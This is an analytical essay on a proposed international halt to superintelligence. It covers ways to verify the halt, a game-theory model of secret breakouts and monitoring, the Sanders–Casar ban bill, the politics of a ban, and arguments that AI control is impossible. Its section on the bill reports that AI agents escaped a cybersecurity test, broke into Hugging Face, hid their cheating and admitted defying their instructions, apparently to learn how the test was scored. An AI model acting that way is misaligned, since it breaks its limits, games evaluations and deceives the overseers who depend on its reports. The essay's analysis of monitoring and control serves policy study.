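Anyone working on a secret AI project might reveal it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Senator Warner's office, 2026). An agreement to halt AI development could add anonymous reporting channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

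Inspectors could also interview researchers and officials and look for contradictions in their answers. Intelligence agencies could recruit informants, intercept communications and track chip purchases. These methods need no new technology, and they can expose a project too small for satellites to find. They work less well against a small, loyal team in a country that punishes informers severely. AI agents would also help a cheater, because a project that relied on them would need fewer people who could reveal it.

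### Limits on research

The agreement also restricts research, which is much harder to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for detecting or preventing forbidden research. Some, such as search warrants and undercover operations, target secret projects. Declared AI organisations might have resident auditors, monitoring software on employees' computers, and automatic reviews of their code. Inspectors could also check what people ask AI models to do on monitored chips, and governments could try to stop models that can do AI research from spreading.

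Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people might need watching. The number could be as low as a few thousand if only technical staff at the leading companies are included, or as high as tens of millions if all software engineers and everyone at AI chip companies are included. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

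Research is harder to detect than chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Someone can explain an idea in a conversation, and testing it may take very little hardware. Scher cites a study that found developers had produced about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the size of the smallest cluster that members must register, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of eight or fewer.

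Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more computing power. Scher therefore considers it especially useful to review the code of training runs on monitored chips. If a run used an unfamiliar technique, inspectors could ask where it came from. Researchers working in secret could still make discoveries on their own chips, but they would have trouble using those discoveries at scale.

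AI that can do research by itself would weaken most of these methods, because a secret project would then need only chips, not human experts. Scher warns that a government could also use close monitoring tools to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

### Gan's model of when cooperation holds

Detecting a breakout helps only if the other side still has time to respond. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). Two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, and either might secretly restart. When the pause begins, the leader has an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, and the follower is six months behind.

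A follower that breaks out makes progress through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of ideas from the leader. If its own research advances at a rate *a* and diffusion closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month, it catches up with a leader that has stopped after

*T* = (1/*δ*) ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) months.

Diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, since there is less left to copy. If diffusion initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, the follower takes about twelve months to close a six-month lead.

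This formula treats the follower's own research as constant, but the full model lets it speed up as computing power grows. In the example, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries obey the pause. A follower that breaks out on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that waits a year needs 8.61 months, and one that waits two years needs 5.74 months. The gap between the countries' AI systems is the same in each case, but the longer the follower waits, the less time the leader has to discover the breakout and restart its programme.

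Gan then asks whether cheating pays. Each government values a pause that both sides respect at 2.5 and a race at 1.0. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the cheater and leaves the other country with 0.6. If monitoring would detect a breakout at a rate of *m* per month, the chance of catching it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught ends up in a race, so cheating does not pay as long as

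2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*).

This simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. The shorter the time to respond, the more monitoring the countries need.

Monitoring at rate *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation raises that payoff by 1.5 compared with a race, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month. At that rate, deterrence works only if the leader has at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to respond. The follower's catch-up time drops below this at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

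Changing the assumptions moves the date considerably:

| Assumption | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
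| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. In the game, that reduction raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and increases what each country will pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not actually fail at month 31.8, because the game no longer applies by then. So little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

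The dates are illustrative because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence for them. The main example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may last only until month 12.4. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough for the follower to win. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first once it restarts on schedule, so a follower's breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

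The model also assumes that the leader would rather race than stay paused while its rival advances, which is less plausible if alignment is very hard. When Gan uses the simulation's higher risks, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader initially prefers to stay paused even after discovering a breakout. The follower would know this, so the threat to restart could not deter it. Safety research eventually makes a race less deadly and the threat believable, but cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that expected any race to be fatal would never want to restart, so it would need to threaten something else, such as the sanctions or attacks on data centres that the MIRI agreement allows.

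In the model, the minimum level of monitoring that deters a breakout would also catch only 32% of attempts in time. This is enough to discourage a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but it offers little protection against one that misjudges the odds. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require *m* = ln(10)/12, or about 0.19 per month, at the start of the pause, which is more than three times the level the countries would pay for.

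The MIRI agreement would let its Council limit chip production, which could slow or stop the growth in computing power that shortens the response time. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong essay about another proposed coordinated slowdown, instead argues that more computing power is useful while countries cooperate, as long as they prepare ways to make it easier to control if the deal collapses. It also considers a collapse more likely to cause trouble than a secret project. Inspectors would notice if a government expelled them and seized its monitored chips, but better detection alone would not give other states more time to respond.

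### Lessons from earlier arms control

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows that rivals can accept close inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. Each country also stationed permanent inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, much as a halt would need inspectors at chip factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. Agreements on long-range nuclear weapons also allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and prohibited interference.

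The record on chemical weapons is more mixed. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and international inspectors had verified the destruction. But the convention's investigators concluded that Syria's air force used sarin in 2017, after Syria had joined in 2013 and given up its declared weapons. The convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. No member has ever used that right, according to Scher. The MIRI agreement would depend on similar inspections to find undeclared chips, so its members would have to be more willing to confront one another than the convention's members have been.

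The Biological Weapons Convention failed much more seriously. It opened for signature in 1972 without a system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined, then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The Soviet Union kept it going for years because much of the work looked like ordinary biology.

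AI research could be hidden among legitimate work in the same way. It is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because private companies do most of it and expect large profits. Scher compares controlling it with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of about $4 trillion in 2025. Governments also do not yet agree that superintelligence is dangerous, whereas they did agree that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons were.

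An AI agreement may also be able to tolerate less cheating than a nuclear one. A few hidden missiles hardly change the balance when each side has thousands of nuclear weapons, but if pessimists about alignment are right, one hidden AI project that succeeds could kill everyone. Algorithmic progress could also make cheating harder to detect by shrinking the sites that inspectors must find, while the number of missiles needed to threaten a rival does not shrink in the same way.

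A halt has one advantage over nuclear arms control. A country that secretly builds nuclear weapons can expect to control them, but a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence would be among its victims. Leaders would have little reason to cheat if they believed this, but a great deal to gain if they thought their own scientists could control the superintelligence, and inspectors cannot verify which they believe.

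## Political support for a ban and the opposition to it

Inspectors can enforce a halt only after governments agree to one. The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have not agreed. Proposals to ban superintelligence first appeared in open letters, and since late 2025 they have also appeared in bills before the US Congress and the British Parliament.

### From open letters to legislation

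In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab stopped. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted it to last until scientists had reached a broad consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". They did not specify who would judge the consensus or how to measure the buy-in. Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) quoted both appeals in a draft bill that March to stop the construction of new AI data centres.

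An incident in July 2026 gave lawmakers a more concrete reason to act. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

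On 3 September, Sanders cited the attack when he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The bill was also a response to security lapses at Anthropic and Meta, according to Common Dreams.

### The US bill

Sanders, an independent, and Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, released the text of their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone in the US to build or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced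 AI.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an outline by Sanders and Casar from early September, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The department would monitor the most powerful systems throughout their development and use, and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though pessimists expect that by then people would no longer be able to destroy it. The US would have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

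The pause is much weaker than the MIRI agreement. Its threshold is ten times higher than MIRI's upper limit, and it would end once officials had written their rules, even if no one had learned to align a superintelligence. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then in about two years developers could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁵ today, so the department would have to keep lowering the threshold.

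Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

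### Whether the bill would outlaw existing AI

The outline and the later bill text define superintelligence differently. Each definition has two tests, and a system that meets either one would be illegal. Casar has also described a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics".

| Test | Source | Would AI in use in late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily do so after modification | Outline | Very probably |
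| Beats people in most domains or tasks | Bill text | Depends on which people and which tasks |
| Can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity (the bill text adds its destruction) | Both | Probably not, but nobody can test this safely |
| Can help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify its own functions | Casar's description of the bill | Yes, at least for deception |

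The outline's first test would ban AGI and some weaker systems as well as superintelligence, because AGI would have to master more than "a broad range" of tasks.

The bill text sets a higher threshold, but regulators would still have to choose whom to compare a model with. Current models may outperform an average adult at most written tasks, yet none of the six that Hong tested on real work met the standard expected of an employee.

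Whether a model is legal also depends on how regulators count tasks. Suppose they list 60 short written tasks and 40 long projects, and a model beats people at 55 of the short tasks and none of the projects. It wins on 55% of the list, so it is illegal. If the list had 40 short tasks and 60 projects, the model would win on about 37% of it at the same success rates, so it would be legal.

The test about disempowering humanity addresses pessimists' fears more directly, but a developer cannot safely find out whether a system passes. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by relying on its training limits. These are easier to apply, but they can cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones that need little computing. The outline also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, and a prosecutor might apply that phrase to a system that is merely good at hacking or propaganda.

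Casar's list of precursor characteristics is the broadest test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating, so AI can already deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. This is a strong objection if the bill forbids those traits outright. But Stan describes one of them, an AI's ability to change its own functions, only as a warning sign. Casar also says the bill would not pause all AI, so he evidently does not intend the broadest reading. With 20 years in prison at stake, the wording needs to be clearer, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

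A narrower definition, covering only systems that beat the best experts at every task, would let a company legally build one that beat them at all but a few. Pessimists think such a system might be lethal. Nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins, so lawmakers who want a safety margin will probably have to ban some harmless systems.

### Britain and the United Nations

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026 that would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.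 They also asked Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing".

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Few such bills pass, even when the government does not object. The letter shows cross-party support, but its signatories are only about one in twenty members of the two houses.

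World leaders discussed the subject at the UN General Assembly later that month. On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 states in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The same day, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. On 22 September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The next day, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents.

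These appeals fall well short of a ban, and governments can agree that people should control AI without agreeing on what to stop building. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but called for "practical solutions", including licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

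### The positions of the United States and China

President Trump has argued for the opposite of a ban. At the UN on 22 September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and promised to keep the US ahead of China, Roll Call reports. At the start of the month, his officials co-hosted a G20 meeting that produced the Carolina Principles, which advise against creating new regulators specifically for AI. All G20 members, including China and Britain, endorsed the principles, according to Forkast.

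Not all members of Congress who want a deal with China are asking for a ban. When Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Official Chinese sources discuss the danger more openly. In November 2026, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

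The essay suggests that party officials now take the risk seriously enough to discuss it in public, but the essay does not bind the government. Safety standards also assume that companies will keep developing AI. Neither country has offered to cap its training runs or let the other's inspectors into its data centres, both of which the MIRI agreement would require.

### What the polls predict

Polls find that most Americans are uneasy about AI, but they seldom ask about a ban on superintelligence:

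- In a poll of US adults that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast".
- Quinnipiac asked Americans in September 2026 how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were somewhat or very concerned.
- The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

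The last question comes closest to a ban, but the 64% includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who never want it. Only the second group clearly agrees with the permanent ban that Sanders and Casar propose. The institute also campaigns for a prohibition, so it has an interest in the result.

People can also want less AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. In another AP-NORC poll, which Cappelletti cites, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Cleaner data centres might satisfy those respondents.

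People can support a ban in a survey without giving anything up, but an actual ban could mean losing products or medical advances, and a voter who agrees with it may care more about prices. Even overwhelming support may not produce a law. In 2013, around nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to expand them failed in the Senate. Polls are a better guide to what politicians will talk about. Several possible candidates for president in 2028 rushed to release AI proposals in September 2026, but a proposal for more oversight satisfies someone who thinks AI is moving too fast just as well as a proposal for a ban.

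### The arguments against a ban

Some opponents think it is too early to restrict superintelligence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that the debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argued in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) that calls for a ban rest on speculation and that current systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats".

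The Hugging Face attack has weakened the second claim, because the agents coordinated in acting against their instructions. The attack does not prove that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but supporters of a ban reply that such proof would come too late. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for "another warning shot". If LeCun is right that superintelligence is far away, a ban on it alone would also have few drawbacks for now. This argument does not apply to the pause on advanced AI, which would affect companies immediately.

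ITIF would rather monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. This works if early failures are small enough to learn from, which pessimists doubt. The Carolina Principles similarly favour existing regulators, who know their own industries. But those regulators judge AI used in their own fields, such as medicine, while Sanders and Casar want officials to review a general system before anyone builds it.

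When the bill appeared, ITIF (2026) objected that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar also expects medical breakthroughs from AI and points out that the bill leaves many systems unrestricted. Still, the pause would delay any benefits that depend on systems above the threshold.

The most politically powerful objection is that a ban would hand the lead to China. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with Xi. But Reagan did not disarm before reaching a deal, while this bill would pause American development before China had agreed to anything. Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up in about six months, and a new department could easily take longer than that to hire staff and write rules.

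Supporters can reply that a lead is worthless if nobody can control what the winner builds. That is a good reason for both countries to stop, but a US pause would not by itself make China stop, and Americans would face the same danger if China built superintelligence first. The bill's sponsors therefore need an agreement with China before the pause begins or soon after.

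## Permanent prohibition or a pause with an end

Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, while the Future of Life Institute's statement would allow it once scientists agreed it was safe and the public accepted it. Both policies forbid the same thing at first, but if alignment research succeeds, only the institute's could allow superintelligence to be built.

The idea of giving up a dangerous technology, known as relinquishment, goes back to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in April 2000, Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because their products could copy themselves and a small group with the right knowledge could make them. Joy wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and to limit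 the search for the knowledge behind them, much as countries had renounced biological weapons. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes Joy's warning that "the last chance to assert control" was "rapidly approaching". In 2026, according to Axios, Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

### Whether control is impossible

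Joy feared that people might lose control of their machines. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks they would certainly lose control of superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). "It has to be a permanent ban." Keeping control would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes and whoever tries to hack or misuse it, but complex software does make mistakes.

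Yampolskiy has to show that the risk from a superintelligence would not fall fast enough for a catastrophe to be avoided indefinitely, which past software failures cannot show. If a superintelligence has a constant 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through a thousand years without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and it keeps falling toward zero over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 86%.

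The 2020 paper attempts an actual proof. It distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond to a passenger who wants it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and drives to the gym, because it thinks the passenger needs exercise.

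Yampolskiy argues that explicit control fails when someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", since it can only obey by disobeying. With delegated control, the AI is in charge. The other two kinds of control trade some control for some safety and guarantee neither.

The paradox is real but harmless, because a car could answer that the order makes no sense and its owner would lose nothing important. The proof also concerns 100% certainty, which engineers never achieve with anything. Yampolskiy replies that partial safety is not enough when everyone's life is at stake. But he accepts in the same paper that a compromise system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk, so the dispute is about how large the risk is.

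In another proof, Yampolskiy argues that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. That may be true of individual decisions, but safety depends on knowing what a system will never do, which may be easier to predict. For example, a weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can predict that they will all be legal.

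### What computability theory proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, offer a more rigorous result. They prove that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people:

1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that runs *T* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
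3. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* finishes, so the checker's answer tells us whether *T* finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every *T*, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to any property of program behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as being aligned.

The proof shows that no checker works for all programs, but it does not rule out checking any particular AI. For example, a program that prints a greeting and stops is plainly harmless. Yampolskiy acknowledges that the result holds only for arbitrary programs.

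Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, has since shown how much this matters. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as any program of its size can before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state programs would ever stop. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), the work of an online collaboration, settles every one with a computer-checked proof of more than 27,000 lines. The behavior of some individual programs cannot be proved, but engineers can choose not to build those programs. For example, mathematicians have designed one with fewer than a thousand states that never stops if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, although those axioms cannot prove that it never stops.

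Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this choice helps. A superintelligence would be able to run any program and would take the whole state of the world as its input, so they think it could not belong to a class simple enough to verify. The theorem does not establish this judgement about engineering. Programmers have verified seL4, the core of an operating system, even though it is written in C, a language that can express any program. They could do so because they had an exact description of what it should do. Nobody has an exact description of "does not harm people", and this is probably a bigger obstacle than Turing's theorem.

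Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose building AI from parts already proved safe and ensuring that it always finishes its computation. One could then, in principle, test every input, but inputs of only 300 bits would give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. This guarantees alignment as the judge defines it, but someone still has to write the judge. The judge also checks only the output, while the harm may come from what people and machines do with it later.

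Self-improvement makes alignment harder to verify. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people might verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system will stay safe after it rewrites itself. Having a second AI supervise the first would not solve this, because the second would need a supervisor too. Lasting certification would then be possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing, which Gumbau Mezquita equates with narrow AI.

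The theorem is about all possible self-modifying systems taken together, so a designer could still build one that accepts a change only with a proof that the change is safe. The system would lose some generality, because it would have to reject many good changes that it could not prove safe, but the theorem doesn't show that this would make it too weak to count as a superintelligence. Computability theory does rule out a universal test for whatever AI a company trains. It leaves open whether people could design a superintelligence that they can check, but nobody knows how to do that.

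### Selection among self-sufficient machines

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the systems theorist Forrest Landry, argues that AGI would kill everyone whatever goals it started with. *The Control Problem*, Ellen's account of the argument, defines AGI more strictly than usual, as learning machinery that can maintain and reproduce all its own parts without people. The argument has four premises:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep replacing them, and over time its population of parts changes.
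2. Parts whose side effects happen to help them survive and multiply become more common, without anyone planning it.
3. Machines need different conditions from people. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, and computers run best in extreme cold, while human bodies need something near room temperature.
4. The AI cannot detect, predict and correct enough of its parts' side effects to stop the drift.

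If all four hold, the machinery slowly makes the Earth uninhabitable.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Selection needs variations that persist, but computers can copy programs almost perfectly and compare the copies to catch errors. Ellen answers that selection also acts on physical side effects that no sensor detects. However, a change big enough to kill everyone would be hard to miss, and an AI would only need to correct the dangerous side effects faster than they accumulate.

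In the comments on *The Control Problem*, a reader objected that the argument shows at most a practical impossibility, because people and whole societies can resist dangerous incentives. Ellen answered that AGI would differ from people in crucial ways, and that a practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI. It would justify restrictions, but a permanent ban needs a stronger argument, because people sometimes overcome practical obstacles. The reader later cited India's Hindu majority, which has never accepted using cows for meat. Ellen replied that examples from present-day society tend to leave out essential parts of the argument, which is about self-sufficient machinery. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a project Ellen leads with Landry as adviser, acknowledges that nobody has yet constructed a mathematical proof.

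The argument, even if sound, applies only to machinery that no longer needs people. Governments could adopt a narrower rule that keeps people essential to making chips or generating power, although companies would face pressure to automate those jobs too.

### "Control Inversion"

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that people would lose control even of a perfectly aligned superintelligence. In *Control Inversion*, he says that people have meaningful control of a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down.

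Aguirre compares humanity to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, and so has less than ten minutes to think in each eight-hour working day. The staff may be completely loyal, but they cannot stop work whenever they need an answer. The newsletter Import AI describes how such a company would develop well-meaning procedures for getting around its boss. Aguirre also imagines an AGI devoted to its creator, a potted fern that can answer one question a week. Competition makes this worse, because a company or army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

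The slow executive could still reserve a few decisions. Ten minutes a day is enough to approve or reject one major plan, but the executive would have to rely on the staff's summary of it. Even honest staff would shape the decision by choosing what to include. An aligned superintelligence could wait and explain itself if its users wanted that, but it would lose much of its speed. People would have to choose how much control to give up for faster results. Yampolskiy compares giving up all control to being a baby, whose parents provide loving care but make the decisions.

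A permanent ban would not remove this problem because, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Aguirre does not call for a permanent ban either. *Control Inversion* accepts that formally verified systems, expanded gradually and with extreme care, might in theory provide a controllable superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) says people may one day choose to build such systems, if humanity as a whole decides to.

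### Consent and premature exits

A superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people not yet born, but only a few people would decide to build it. Many people think no generation has the right to take such a risk on behalf of all the others. This is a strong objection to letting private companies decide. It is less clear that it supports a permanent ban, because future people cannot consent to that either. A later generation can lift a ban but cannot undo extinction, which is a good reason to wait. It is also a reason not to make the ban permanent, since a permanent ban is meant to take the decision away from later generations.

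Supporters of a permanent ban also distrust any condition for ending it, because companies with fortunes at stake could fund favourable research, help choose the tests and promote friendly experts. MIRI (2024) concedes that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to proceed. Conditions can also be impossible to meet. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence* argues that nobody could ever clearly satisfy the two conditions in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which therefore amounts to a permanent ban.

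Some past moratoriums have ended within a few years, and others have lasted for decades. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, US authorities relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA within about five years, as evidence accumulated that the research was safer than biologists had feared. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and planned to review the decision by 1990. The suspension is still in force, although Norway hunts under a formal objection and Japan left the commission in 2019.

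A ban with no exit condition can still end early, because legislatures can repeal their own laws and states can amend or leave treaties. Without agreed conditions, people who wanted to end the ban would not have to prove anything in particular. But a permanent ban is easier to understand and defend than one that ends when a technical standard is met, because officials can reinterpret the standard.

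### The case for eventually building it

Some of the strongest supporters of a halt oppose making it permanent. MIRI says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, and cites an essay by Nate Soares, *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*. Soares also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he and Yampolskiy agree about stopping now but disagree about whether the halt should be permanent. In an interview that Yampolskiy quotes, Soares's co-author Yudkowsky said he would feel "very relaxed" about the chances of eventually solving alignment if people had 200 years and no penalty for failing.

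The main argument for building superintelligence someday is the size of the possible future. Civilisation could last for billions of years and spread to other stars, and superintelligence might make that future much larger and better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the permanent loss of such potential as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies. But in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he showed that the same reasoning supports waiting. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years gives up one millionth of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1% of that future, or ten thousand times as much.

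Whether to build superintelligence depends on how good the future could be without it. If a future with safe superintelligence has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and the best future without superintelligence has a value of *v*, then building it has a higher expected value than never building it when the chance of success is greater than *v*. Someone who thinks people could flourish almost as well without it might set *v* at 0.9 and would want at least a 90% chance of success. At *v* = 0.01, a 2% chance would be enough, which means accepting a 98% chance of killing everyone. Few people would agree to that, so the decision cannot rest on the size of the future alone. A pause makes the choice less stark because researchers can raise the chance of success before anyone takes the risk.

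*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a philosophy chapter, finds too little reason to believe that people are close to building a superintelligence that could solve major human problems. This is a good argument against accepting serious harm now for the sake of such a system, but it has less bearing on what a superintelligence might do for people in a thousand years.

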